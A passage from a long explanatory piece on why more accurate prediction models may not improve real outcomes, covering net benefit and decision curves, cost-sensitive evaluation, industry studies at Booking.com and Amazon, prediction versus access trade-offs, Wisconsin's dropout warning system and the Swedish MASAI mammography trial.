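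Net benefit needs only a threshold, which doctors can often supply more easily than two prices. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking a urologist how many men they would be willing to biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. If the answer is 10, the threshold is 10%.

They apply this to an invented study of 100 men with high levels of prostate specific antigen, a protein in the blood that can indicate cancer. Doctors would normally biopsy all of them, and 25 have an aggressive cancer. A new test flags 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25, which gives it a sensitivity of 88%. It spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.164, against 0.167 for a biopsy for everyone, so the doctors would do slightly better without it. A urologist who would do no more than five biopsies to find one cancer would do better with the test,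 because at a threshold of 20% its net benefit is 0.095, against 0.063 for a biopsy for everyone.

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to show all these answers at once in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody, and researchers can draw one from nothing more than the data on which they test a model. The table gives some points on the curves for the clinic's choices, as net benefit per 1,000 people:

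| Threshold | A miss is as bad as | Flag everyone | Model A | Model B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 false alarms | 40.4 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 0.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | −55.6 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | −187.5 | 11.3 | 15.8 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 false alarms | −583.3 | −28.3 | −8.0 | 0 |

Model A is the best choice for thresholds between about 1.7% and 11.6%, and Model B from there to about 34.5%. Below that range the clinic should flag everyone, and above it nobody. (The table treats both models as tests with fixed yes-or-no answers. If they gave probabilities, their sensitivity and specificity would change with the threshold, and each would have a better chance at the extremes.)

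A model may be only slightly better than treating everyone. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX beat both simple strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. But nearly half of the women in their data had cancer, so advanced surgery for everyone was already a strong option. At a threshold of 10%, surgery for everyone would have a net benefit of 0.428, compared with 0.443 for ADNEX. ADNEX's advantage is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women.

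Readers should compare options within a row of the table, not across rows. Model A leads by 3 per 1,000 at a threshold of 5%, and Model B leads by 4.5 per 1,000 at 20%, but B's lead isn't necessarily worth more. If the threshold is higher because misses cost less, while false alarms still cost $500, A's lead is worth $285,000 per 10,000 people and B's is worth $90,000. If the threshold is higher because false alarms cost more, while misses still cost $10,000, A's lead is worth $300,000 and B's is worth $450,000. For this reason, Millard and colleagues warn against comparing or adding up net benefit across thresholds without further assumptions.

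### When staff time is limited

The calculations so far assume that every person a model flags gets a response. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) dropped that assumption in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*. They used records of 19,331 surgical admissions to a University of California, Los Angeles hospital in 2017 and 2018. In 969 cases (5%), the patient was readmitted through the emergency department within 30 days.

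In their simulation, one nurse on a nurse practitioner's salary tries to prevent these readmissions. Each working day, the nurse sees up to eight patients, starting with those at the highest predicted risk and skipping anyone already seen. The researchers assumed that visits prevent 10% of the readmissions that would otherwise happen among the patients seen. They took the cost of each readmission from national averages and subtracted the nurse's pay from the savings.

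They compared four ways of predicting risk. HOSPITAL and LACE are standard scores that many hospitals use. The other two are the researchers' own statistical models, one of which uses laboratory results. The table shows the results when the nurse worked only on Mondays, which cost $72,600 over the whole period. The last column gives the share of readmissions a visit must prevent to cover the nurse's pay, calculated from the researchers' figures.

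| Prediction method | AUC | Net benefit per 1,000 (10% threshold) | Readmissions among patients seen | Net savings | Break-even effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with lab results | 0.854 | 18.1 | 258 | $301,990 | 1.9% |
| Model without lab results | 0.728 | 5.3 | 155 | $150,600 | 3.3% |
| LACE | 0.737 | 5.0 | 91 | $59,490 | 5.5% |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 4.9 | 86 | $52,640 | 5.8% |

The model without lab results has a slightly lower AUC than LACE and almost the same net benefit, but it saves two and a half times as much money because its predictions are ready as soon as surgery ends. HOSPITAL and LACE use the length of the patient's stay, which nobody knows until the day of discharge, so a nurse relying on them can choose only among the patients leaving that day. Neither AUC nor net benefit accounts for when a prediction becomes available.

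Better predictions were worth most when staff time was scarcest. When the nurse worked only on Mondays, the lab-based model led to visits with three times as many patients who would later be readmitted as HOSPITAL did. When the nurse worked Monday to Friday and saw about 4,200 patients over the period, the ratio fell to about one and a half. On that schedule, the lab-based model saved $523,850 and HOSPITAL saved $181,330. If the nurse could see every patient, the choice of model would make no difference.

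The two standard scores lose money if the visits aren't effective enough. *Beyond predictive metrics*, the team's own summary, puts the break-even effectiveness at around 6–7%. The paper puts it at 5.5–6% for the Monday schedule, and its figures imply about 7% for the five-day schedule, which is higher because later visits go to patients at lower risk. At 5%, both scores lose money on all three schedules tested.

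The effectiveness figure is therefore crucial, but it is an assumption. Mišić and colleagues consider 10% cautious, since an earlier review of trials found that programmes of this kind cut readmissions by 18% on average. But the hospital had no such programme. The savings also leave out the cost of setting up the software and the effects on patients' health. The ranking of the four methods is more reliable than the dollar amounts. On a given schedule the nurse costs the same whichever method the hospital uses, so a different effectiveness would change all the savings in proportion without changing their order.

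### Counting health instead of money

A clinic may care more about patients' health than about its own bills. A common measure of health benefit is the number needed to treat, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. It is 1 divided by the absolute reduction in risk. If early treatment cuts an ill person's risk of dying from 20% to 10%, the number needed to treat is 10. Treating the 350 of the 500 ill people that model A finds would then prevent about 35 deaths, and treating the 300 that model B finds would prevent about 30.

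Ratios of this kind can mislead when people use them to choose between models. Model A flags 1,300 people, or 37 for each death prevented, and Model B flags 870, or 29 for each. Model B flags fewer people per death prevented, but choosing it means five more deaths. The clinic should compare the additional people flagged with the additional deaths prevented. Moving from B to A means flagging 430 more people to prevent five more deaths, or 86 people for each, and the clinic has to decide whether that is worth it.

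The number needed to treat also helps explain where thresholds come from. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of users a serious side effect, such as a stroke. The drug lowers a 10% risk by one percentage point, so the number needed to treat is 100, and treating 100 people causes one serious side effect on average. If the two harms are equally bad, 10% is the lowest risk that justifies the drug. A drug that cut the risk by a fifth would lower the threshold to 5%. A better treatment can therefore change which prediction model is best, even if the models stay the same.

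The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) accounts for the harm of false alarms and for how long a saved person lives, both of which a count of deaths prevented leaves out. One QALY is a year of life in full health, a year in a state that people value at 70% of full health counts as 0.7, and death counts as 0. Suppose a missed case loses 0.4 QALYs on average and a false alarm loses 0.02, about a week of healthy life. Choosing Model A over Model B then gains 20 QALYs from the 50 extra cases it catches and loses 7.6 from its 380 extra false alarms, for a net gain of 12.4. Net benefit gives the same answer because a miss is again 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the equivalent of 31 extra true positives at 0.4 QALYs each is 12.4.

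To combine health with money, a health service needs a price for a QALY. If it is willing to pay $50,000 per QALY, then 12.4 QALYs are worth $620,000. It could add this to the $310,000 saving as long as it hasn't counted any harm twice.

### What if nobody knows the costs?

One objection is that researchers don't have these numbers. The $10,000 and $500 above are invented, and a paper's figures might be little better. Patients and doctors disagree about how bad a false alarm is, and researchers could pick costs that favour their own model. Those who develop general algorithms have no particular clinic in mind. Drummond and Holte (2006), who work on cost-based evaluation, concede that in such research the right measure "is not so clear".

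*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected cost when false positives and false negatives cost the same. In criminal sentencing, that would make imprisoning an innocent person as bad as releasing a guilty one. A paper that reports only accuracy therefore implicitly assumes equal costs, which is often a worse guess than any expert would make. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, including ICML.

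Someone also has to choose a threshold before anyone can use the model. As Vickers and colleagues point out in the 2019 guide, if nobody can say whether a 40% risk of cancer justifies a biopsy, the model cannot help with the decision, so it has no use whose value could be measured.

Researchers don't need exact costs to choose between two models, because the choice depends only on the ratio of the cost of a false positive to the cost of a false negative. When the full cost matrix can't be estimated, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) recommends estimating the lowest and highest plausible values of that ratio. Vickers and colleagues (2016) show how a urologist might set a similar range for the risk of aggressive cancer that would justify a prostate biopsy. A threshold below 5% makes no sense, because about 5% of all 70-year-old men have an aggressive cancer and doctors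 don't biopsy them all. Biopsies also cause infection in about 4% of men. Few men would refuse a biopsy if their risk was above 20%. The urologist can therefore evaluate a model across thresholds from 5% to 20% without choosing one.

For the clinic, the estimated cost of a miss might range from $3,000 to $20,000, with a false alarm at $500. Choosing Model A over Model B would then lead to anything from a loss of $40,000 to a saving of $810,000. If the clinic's doctors agree that a miss costs at least $5,000, they should choose Model A and don't need to agree on the exact figure. If some of them think it costs $3,000, the choice depends on who is right.

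Researchers who want a single number can average over the range of thresholds. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. Flores and colleagues explain that this equals the average loss from a model's errors if every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Critics object that this average includes thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages only over a plausible interval, such as 5% to 20%. Averaging works well for ranking models, but separate results across the range are easier for a clinic to use because they show where the ranking changes.

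Some researchers try to get the costs from the data instead. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) suggests setting them from the votes of the people who labelled each example. Under its formula, an error on a case where five labellers agreed counts about six times as much as an error on a case where they split three to two. This is a sensible way to be lenient about ambiguous cases, but the votes measure how clear a case is, not how much harm an error does. For example, all five labellers may agree on where a letter should go, even though misrouting it costs only $0.50.

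Authors can still choose convenient costs when they report a range of thresholds, because they also choose the range. An author whose model does better only above 12% could decide that thresholds below 12% are unrealistic. Vickers and colleagues make setting the range the first step in drawing a decision curve, and Van Calster and colleagues ask researchers to publish their protocols in advance. Following both recommendations would mostly solve the problem, because authors would have to commit to a range before they saw which model it favoured.

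### What a paper could report

Medicine has fairly specific guidance. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), by Van Calster and colleagues, assesses 32 measures by two tests. A model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the measure should either describe purely statistical performance or take proper account of the consequences of errors. Accuracy fails the first test, and F1, a popular alternative, is the only measure that fails both.

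They recommend that every study report the AUC, a plot comparing predicted risks with actual outcomes, a plot of how the predicted risks are distributed among people with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve. Only the measure of clinical usefulness converts performance into consequences.

Outside medicine, a paper could meet a lower standard in a few sentences. It would name the decision the model is meant to inform, give the base rate and the number of errors of each kind, and calculate the cost ratio at which the new model becomes better than the old one. For a clinic, it might read: "Among 10,000 people, 500 of them ill, Model A finds 50 more cases than Model B and raises 380 more false alarms. Model A is the better choice if missing a case is worse than 7.6 false alarms." The paper should also compare the model with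 treating everyone and with treating nobody, since either may be better. If somebody has to act on each prediction, it should state how many cases that person can handle and how often the action works.

Researchers don't need to know any prices to do this. Even a paper that tests a general algorithm on the mushroom data could count poisonous mushrooms labeled edible separately from edible ones labeled poisonous, and a reader who knows the harm or expense each mistake causes could convert the counts into money or health.

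## Why may a more accurate model leave outcomes unchanged?

The calculations in the previous section assume that someone acts on better predictions and that the action helps. In practice, a prediction helps people only if it changes a decision, someone carries out that decision, and the result is better than what would have happened anyway. The benefit of a more accurate model can shrink or disappear at any of these steps.

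At the clinic, choosing Model A over Model B would prevent about five more deaths if every ill person the model flagged got treatment. Suppose staff reach only 60% of the people the model flags, and half of those agree to treatment. Choosing Model A then prevents about 1.5 more deaths, or about 0.75 if treatment also works only half as well as the clinic assumed. Model A's sensitivity is still ten points higher than Model B's, because sensitivity, like any offline metric, is computed on stored data without anyone acting on the predictions.

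### Gains that never reach a decision

The clinic flags anyone whose risk is above about 5%. If a new model raises its estimate for an ill person from 20% to 60%, that person now ranks above more of the healthy people, so the AUC goes up. But the clinic would have flagged them anyway. *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?*, from the job site Indeed, lists this among the reasons why better models may not improve the site's products, since a model may improve only on cases far from the threshold.

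Other software can also dilute a model's gain. The job site Indeed orders its listings by a score that combines several predictions. Suppose a site's score is 90% relevance and 10% the chance of being hired. Job X has a relevance of 0.60 and a predicted hiring chance of 0.20, so it scores 0.56. Job Y, with 0.50 and 0.40, scores 0.49. A much better hiring model then gives the true chances, 0.05 and 0.70. The scores become 0.545 and 0.52, and the job seeker still sees Job X first.

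Sometimes the model predicts something other than what the company wants. Indeed once ranked jobs in its emails by the expected number of positive responses to applications, but the emails were meant to produce more hires, and only some of those responses are hires. Its engineers now recommend judging a new model mainly by product metrics, such as applications or their outcomes, and using model scores to check that nothing has got worse.

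People may also disregard a model's output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that officials may ignore a model's predictions altogether if its designers have built in social preferences that the officials don't share.

### Booking.com's trials

The travel site Booking.com has compared offline gains with business gains directly. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) reports that the company had validated hundreds of models through randomised experiments. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes the lessons of about 150 successful applications.

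In a randomised trial, the company randomly assigns visitors to different versions of the site and compares business metrics such as conversion (the share of visitors who book), customer service tickets and cancellations. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a difference in these metrics to the change it made.

The researchers then compared 23 pairs of models, each made up of a new model and an existing one that had already proved its value in an earlier trial. For each pair they calculated the relative difference in an offline metric and in a business metric. The offline metric was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for ranking models. Mean reciprocal rank is the average score across lists, where a list scores 1 point if the right item comes first, half a point if it comes second, a third if third, and so on.

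*Surprise*, a Data Science Central article on the study, reports a correlation of −0.1 between the two differences. A correlation of 1 would mean business gains rose exactly linearly with offline gains, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With only 23 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.45 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with a modest relationship in either direction but not with a strong positive one.

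This figure is weak evidence about the effect of replacing a poor model, because all the existing models were already good. The comparisons also mix different products and metrics. If a 1% gain in AUC is worth a lot on one page of the site and little on another, the overall correlation can be weak even if better models always help on each page. In that case, the equivalence assumption would fail within a single company. Either way, Booking.com could not use the size of an offline gain to predict the size of the business gain.

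All six families of models that the study describes brought business value to Booking.com, and projects that used machine learning tended to have higher returns than successful projects that did not. But later improvements to working models were hard to convert into value.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest four possible reasons why a more accurate model may leave outcomes unchanged. One is value saturation, where the existing model already captures nearly all the available value. If almost everyone who might book after seeing a family-friendly hotel is already seeing one, a model that detects families more reliably will not bring many more bookings.

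Another reason is segment saturation. When the old and new models mostly agree, few users see any change. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides about the study, gives an example in which the old model is right 80% of the time. The new one corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases, so its accuracy is 85%. The two models differ for only 15% of users, so if bookings in that group rise by 2%, overall bookings rise by only 0.3%. Booking.com runs its trials only on users for whom the models differ. This group shrinks as the models improve, which also makes real gains harder to detect.

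The third explanation is that the model has over-optimised a proxy, a quantity that developers use instead of the outcome they care about because it is easier to record. Clicks are a common proxy for bookings. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was looking at. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but were overwhelmed by the number of similar options and booked less. The model would have scored well on an offline metric that counted clicks.

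The last reason is that customers can find it unsettling when a site predicts their wishes too accurately. Bernardi and colleagues call this the uncanny valley, and their example is a system that recommended destinations.

These explanations are plausible, but the correlation cannot show which of them applied in any particular case. In another experiment, the company's researchers isolated the effect of delay by deliberately slowing the site by about 30%, and conversion fell by about 0.5%. A more accurate model often needs more computation, so the delay it adds could cancel the gains from its better predictions.

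The Booking.com result was not unusual for its time. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review, found only a few studies in which offline experiments had predicted the results of trials or user studies. In one case, an algorithm did very poorly offline, but users in a survey accepted it as readily as the others. The review allows that offline metrics may predict business value, but says researchers had yet to show that the small gains typical of academic papers have a strong effect on it.

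Offline gains are now much easier to produce. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that automates research on an industrial recommender. In about 25 days it completed 636 experiments that changed a model, and 560 of them (88%) beat the AUC of the model the business was using by more than 0.000001. The paper separately reports randomised tests of the model changes described in five documents. These tests measured advertising spending, user engagement and the efficiency of acquisition. When hundreds of models beat the baseline within a month, a company needs another way to decide which are worth launching.

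### When offline scores do predict sales

Amazon's researchers found a much closer connection between offline metrics and sales. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank products in search results. It used interleaving, which merges both models' results into a single list for each customer, to measure how many units customers bought. This method is far more sensitive than showing each model to a different group. The difference in sales was statistically significant for 101 pairs.

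The best of the 36 offline metrics tested picked the model that sold more in 98 of the 101 pairs, or 97%, and in 94% of all 114 pairs. A coin toss would be right half the time.

The results depended heavily on the metric. The successful metrics gave a product credit according to whether customers had bought it or how many units they had bought. Others used an estimate of the probability that a customer would buy the product, which the researchers adjusted for the extra attention that products near the top of a list get. The better model scored higher on these other metrics only 62% to 78% of the time.

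Wang and colleagues also tested how often each metric found a statistically significant difference between two models. The metrics that used purchase probabilities did so slightly more often than the others, for more than 99% of pairs in most versions, but they were the least likely to identify correctly which model sold more.

The Amazon and Booking.com results are compatible because Amazon's metrics predicted which of two models would sell more, whereas Booking.com's failed to predict how much more value a new model would bring. Amazon's study also covered a single task and a single business metric and used billions of searches, and its best offline metrics counted purchases, as the business metric did. An offline metric is probably most trustworthy under these conditions. Even then, knowing that one model sells more than another is not enough to tell whether the difference is worth the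 cost of running the better-selling model.

### Forecasts and stock

Shops use forecasts to decide how much to stock, and more accurate forecasts can directly save them money. Suppose a bakery loses $3 of profit for each loaf it could have sold but didn't bake, and $1 for each loaf left over. Under the newsvendor model, a standard textbook model, the bakery should bake more than it expects to sell, because a missed sale costs more than a leftover loaf. If its forecasts are right on average and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* loaves, it should add 0.67 × *s* loaves to the forecast. Its errors then cost an average of about $1.27 × *s* a day.

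When *s* is 20 loaves, the forecast errors cost $25.42 a day. Reducing *s* by 10%, to 18 loaves, also reduces the cost by 10%, to $22.88.

But this assumes the bakery can adjust its output loaf by loaf. If its oven bakes 50 loaves at a time, a baker whose target falls from 213 loaves to 206 will still bake four batches. A shop that has to order a week ahead also gains nothing from a forecast that is more accurate only one day ahead. The saving depends on how finely and how late the business can change its plans, which the forecast error doesn't measure.

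### Better predictions or more places

Even when better predictions improve outcomes, the money spent on them might do more good elsewhere. A school with a tutoring programme could pay for a better way of choosing pupils or for more tutors. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) shows how to compare the two.

Perdomo imagines a planner who can help at most a share *α* of a population. Person *i* would gain *w*ᵢ from the help, in units such as dollars or years of life. The planner has some data on everyone and wants to maximize the total gain. The best policy is to predict each person's gain from the data and help those with the highest predictions, up to the share *α*.

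Suppose that the gains follow a normal distribution with an average of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, and that the predictor explains a share *γ*² of their variance. If *γ*² is 0, the predictor is no better than chance, and if it is 1, the predictor is perfect. When the planner can help less than half of the population and the average gain is positive, the best policy produces an average gain per member of the population of

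*V* = *αμ* + *γσ* × φ(*z*)

Here *z* is the cut-off that a share *α* of a standard normal distribution lies above, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The first term is what the planner would achieve by choosing people at random, and the second is what prediction adds.

The planner can raise *V* by increasing *α* (more places) or *γ* (better prediction). A small increase in *α* adds *μ* + *γσz* per unit, and a small increase in *γ* adds *σ* × φ(*z*). Perdomo calls the first gain divided by the second the prediction-access ratio. When *α* is small, φ(*z*) is close to *αz*. If the average gain is also small compared with the spread, the ratio simplifies to about

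*γ*/*α*

Suppose the predictor explains 9% of the variance, so *γ* is 0.3, and the planner can help 5% of people. The ratio of *γ* to the share helped is 0.3/0.05, or 6. Raising the share helped from 5% to 6% would then add about six times as much benefit as raising *γ* from 0.3 to 0.31.

This is an approximation. Perdomo proves that the ratio lies between a quarter of this value and the full value when places cover less than 5% of the population even after the expansion. At the 5% limit, that range would be 1.5 to 6. Calculating directly from the formula for *V* gives a ratio of 4.65 for steps of 0.01.

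The step in prediction is a step in *γ*, not in the share of variance explained. Raising *γ* from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the variance explained from 9% to only 9.61%. If we instead compare a full percentage point of variance explained with a full percentage point of places, the ratio in this example falls from 4.65 to about 2.9. Adding places is still the better choice if the two steps cost the same, but by a smaller margin.

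A higher average gain favours more places. The table applies Perdomo's formula to a population of 100,000 whose gains average $500, with a standard deviation of $1,000:

| Policy | Total gain | Improvement on the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 places, chosen at random | $2.50 million | |
| 5,000 places, 9% of variance explained (current) | $5.59 million | |
| 5,000 places, 9.61% explained | $5.70 million | $0.10 million |
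| 5,000 places, 10% explained | $5.76 million | $0.17 million |
| 6,000 places, 9% explained | $6.57 million | $0.98 million |

The current predictor more than doubles the gain from choosing at random, but the next improvement to it is worth about a tenth as much as 1,000 more places. People who argue about whether prediction is useful sometimes confuse the value of the predictor with the value of improving it. A good predictor also makes extra places more valuable, because the planner is more likely to give them to people who will benefit.

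The planner still has to compare costs. Perdomo points out that, in public programmes, improving a predictor usually means collecting more information about everyone, such as through extra surveys or medical tests. If a survey costs $5 a person, the planner would spend $500,000 to gain about $100,000. But if the information is already in government records and costs $20,000 to add, the planner would gain about $5 for each dollar spent, compared with about $1.60 from adding 1,000 places at $600 each. In that case the planner should improve the predictor first.

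Perdomo also analyses yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person finds a job. When places are scarce, the ratio is larger in that model than in the first, so the case for expanding access is stronger.

Perdomo limits the result to cases where the help benefits a large share of the population and there are fewer places than people who would benefit. It doesn't apply to something like an invasive medical examination, where a good prediction is also valuable because it spares people who would be harmed. The clinic's false alarms are harms of this kind, so the clinic cannot use the ratio to decide whether to improve its model.

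The planner must also know what each option costs, have a correct statistical model, and be able to predict how much each person would gain. Most real systems instead predict how likely a person is to have a bad outcome. A student with a high risk of dropping out may gain a great deal from tutoring or nothing at all.

### Finding the worst-off

A government agency may care more about reaching the people in greatest need than about the total gain. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) adapts the ratio to this goal. The agency wants to find the worst-off share *β* of a population, such as the poorest 20%, and has the staff to screen a share *α*. It ranks people by how well off it predicts they are and screens those at the bottom. The system's value is the share of the worst-off group it finds.

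They measure predictions by *R*², the share of variance explained, and this time the step is in *R*² itself. Prediction turns out to matter most at the two extremes. The table applies their formula to an agency that wants to find the worst-off 20% and can screen 20% of the population:

| *R*² | Share of the worst-off found | Gain from one more point of *R*² | Gain from screening one more point of the population |
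|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 44% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 99% | 94% | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |

An agency with almost no information gains a lot from its first useful data, because it would otherwise choose nearly at random. An almost perfect predictor makes errors only about people close to the cut-off, and the last improvements remove those errors quickly. Between these extremes, screening more people is better than improving the predictor if the two steps cost the same. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove this for *R*² between 15% and 85%, provided the agency can screen no more people than there are in the group it wants to find.

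"The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off" places most current systems in the middle range of accuracy, where they explain about 20% of the variance. It also tests its theory on records of hundreds of thousands of jobseekers in Germany, with the aim of identifying those at risk of long-term unemployment. The data did not meet the assumptions of the mathematical model, but screening more people still helped more than improving the predictions, and its advantage grew when larger improvements were compared.

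This measure doesn't cover anything after the agency finds someone, and it treats screening a person who turns out not to need help as harmless. It therefore can't show how much better off anyone is afterwards.

### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, long enough for researchers to study its effects. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle school student, such as test scores, family income and the size of the school, to estimate the chance that the student would finish high school on time. It then sorted students into risk categories, which school counsellors mainly used to decide which new students to look at first.

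*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The predictions were good. About 97% of the students the system rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk and close to 90% of students statewide.

The researchers used regression discontinuity to test whether the predictions helped. The system labelled students high-risk if their score fell on the wrong side of a cut-off. Students just on either side of the cut-off had almost the same risk, but only those on one side got the label. If the labelled students near the cut-off graduated noticeably more often, the researchers could attribute the difference to the label and whatever help came with it.

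The label's estimated effect was a 5% increase in a student's chance of graduating on time. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be substantial, zero or slightly negative. The result was still uncertain for schools that actively used the system. The method measures the effect only for students near a cut-off, and students with much higher risk may have benefited more or less.

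Earlier trials also found little benefit. In 2014, the US Department of Education ran a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to show whether more students graduated.

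One possible reason is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. The department recommended starting with high-risk students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, it did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. Without those records, it is impossible to tell whether the help was ineffective or students never got it. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked both resources and guidance.

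They also argue that a much simpler system would have worked just as well. Information about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average family income, already predicts dropout well. Adding information about individual students makes the predictions slightly more accurate, but they found that this would not have led more students to graduate.

Suppose one student has a 60% chance of graduating and another has a 75% chance, and tutoring would raise either chance by five points. A more accurate model might correctly rank the first student as more at risk, but tutoring either one adds the same expected number of graduates. The school only needs to avoid tutoring students who are almost certain to graduate anyway, and data on schools and districts are enough for that.

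This argument depends on help working equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring helped some of these students much more than others, it would be worth identifying the ones who would benefit most. But the school would need a model that predicts the benefit of tutoring, and a more accurate estimate of dropout risk might not provide that.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that identifying students at risk was not the main obstacle to reducing dropout in Wisconsin. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and they argue that bringing those schools up to the state average would have an outsized effect. They believe the finding may hold in similar states, such as Minnesota and Illinois, but caution against applying it to places as different as New York City, because it arises from the sharp economic segregation between Wisconsin's districts.

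## What have trials shown about health and lives?

Two research teams have tested AI tools in everyday medical care and followed the patients afterwards, one in Swedish breast cancer screening and one in Kenyan primary care clinics. In both places, clinicians did better on some measures when they had the tool, but it is less clear that patients ended up healthier.

### Mammograms in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each one. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could replace part of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

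In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas. Under the protocol, radiologists were to look at these marks only after their own reading. Radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests. The same radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

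Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) published the results on workload and detection in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
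|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They tend to be aggressive. Their rate was the MASAI trial's primary outcome, which determined how many women the trial needed.

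### The 12% in the headlines

Lund University's announcement of the final results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, lists 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support (82 against 93). The count is accurate, but some of the press reported the difference as an effect of AI support. The medical news site AusDoc ran the headline "AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%", and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases".

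The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. For every 100,000 women screened, that is between about 62 fewer interval cancers and 32 more, with a best estimate of 21 fewer. The p-value was 0.41, far above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which describes the trial enthusiastically, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

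The trial established non-inferiority, which means the data ruled out the new method being worse by more than an acceptable margin chosen in advance. The MASAI team set the margin at 20%, about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and calculated that they needed 100,000 women to test it. The top of the confidence interval was 1.18, just below the 1.20 that the margin allowed.

Radiologists in the AI group did 48,444 fewer readings, a cut of 44.2%, and a screening programme that is short of radiologists might gladly accept equal performance in exchange for that saving. This is a reduction in readings, not hours, so if reading an image and then checking the AI's marks takes longer than a normal reading, the saving in time is smaller than 44%. Hernström and colleagues note that whether the saving is cost-effective depends on the price of the AI system, and an economic analysis is under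 way.

By the standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction in interval cancers. Larger effects can be confirmed with far fewer women. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* cites DENSE, a Dutch randomised trial in which inviting women for an additional MRI scan halved interval cancers.

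Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds in the AI group, with 75 invasive cancers against 89 in the control group, 38 large ones against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. They present these counts only as description. Even for the last and largest difference, a rough confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08. It is encouraging that all three counts are lower with AI, but they come from overlapping groups of the same 175 cancers, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

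### What the rise in sensitivity means

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the other group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers.

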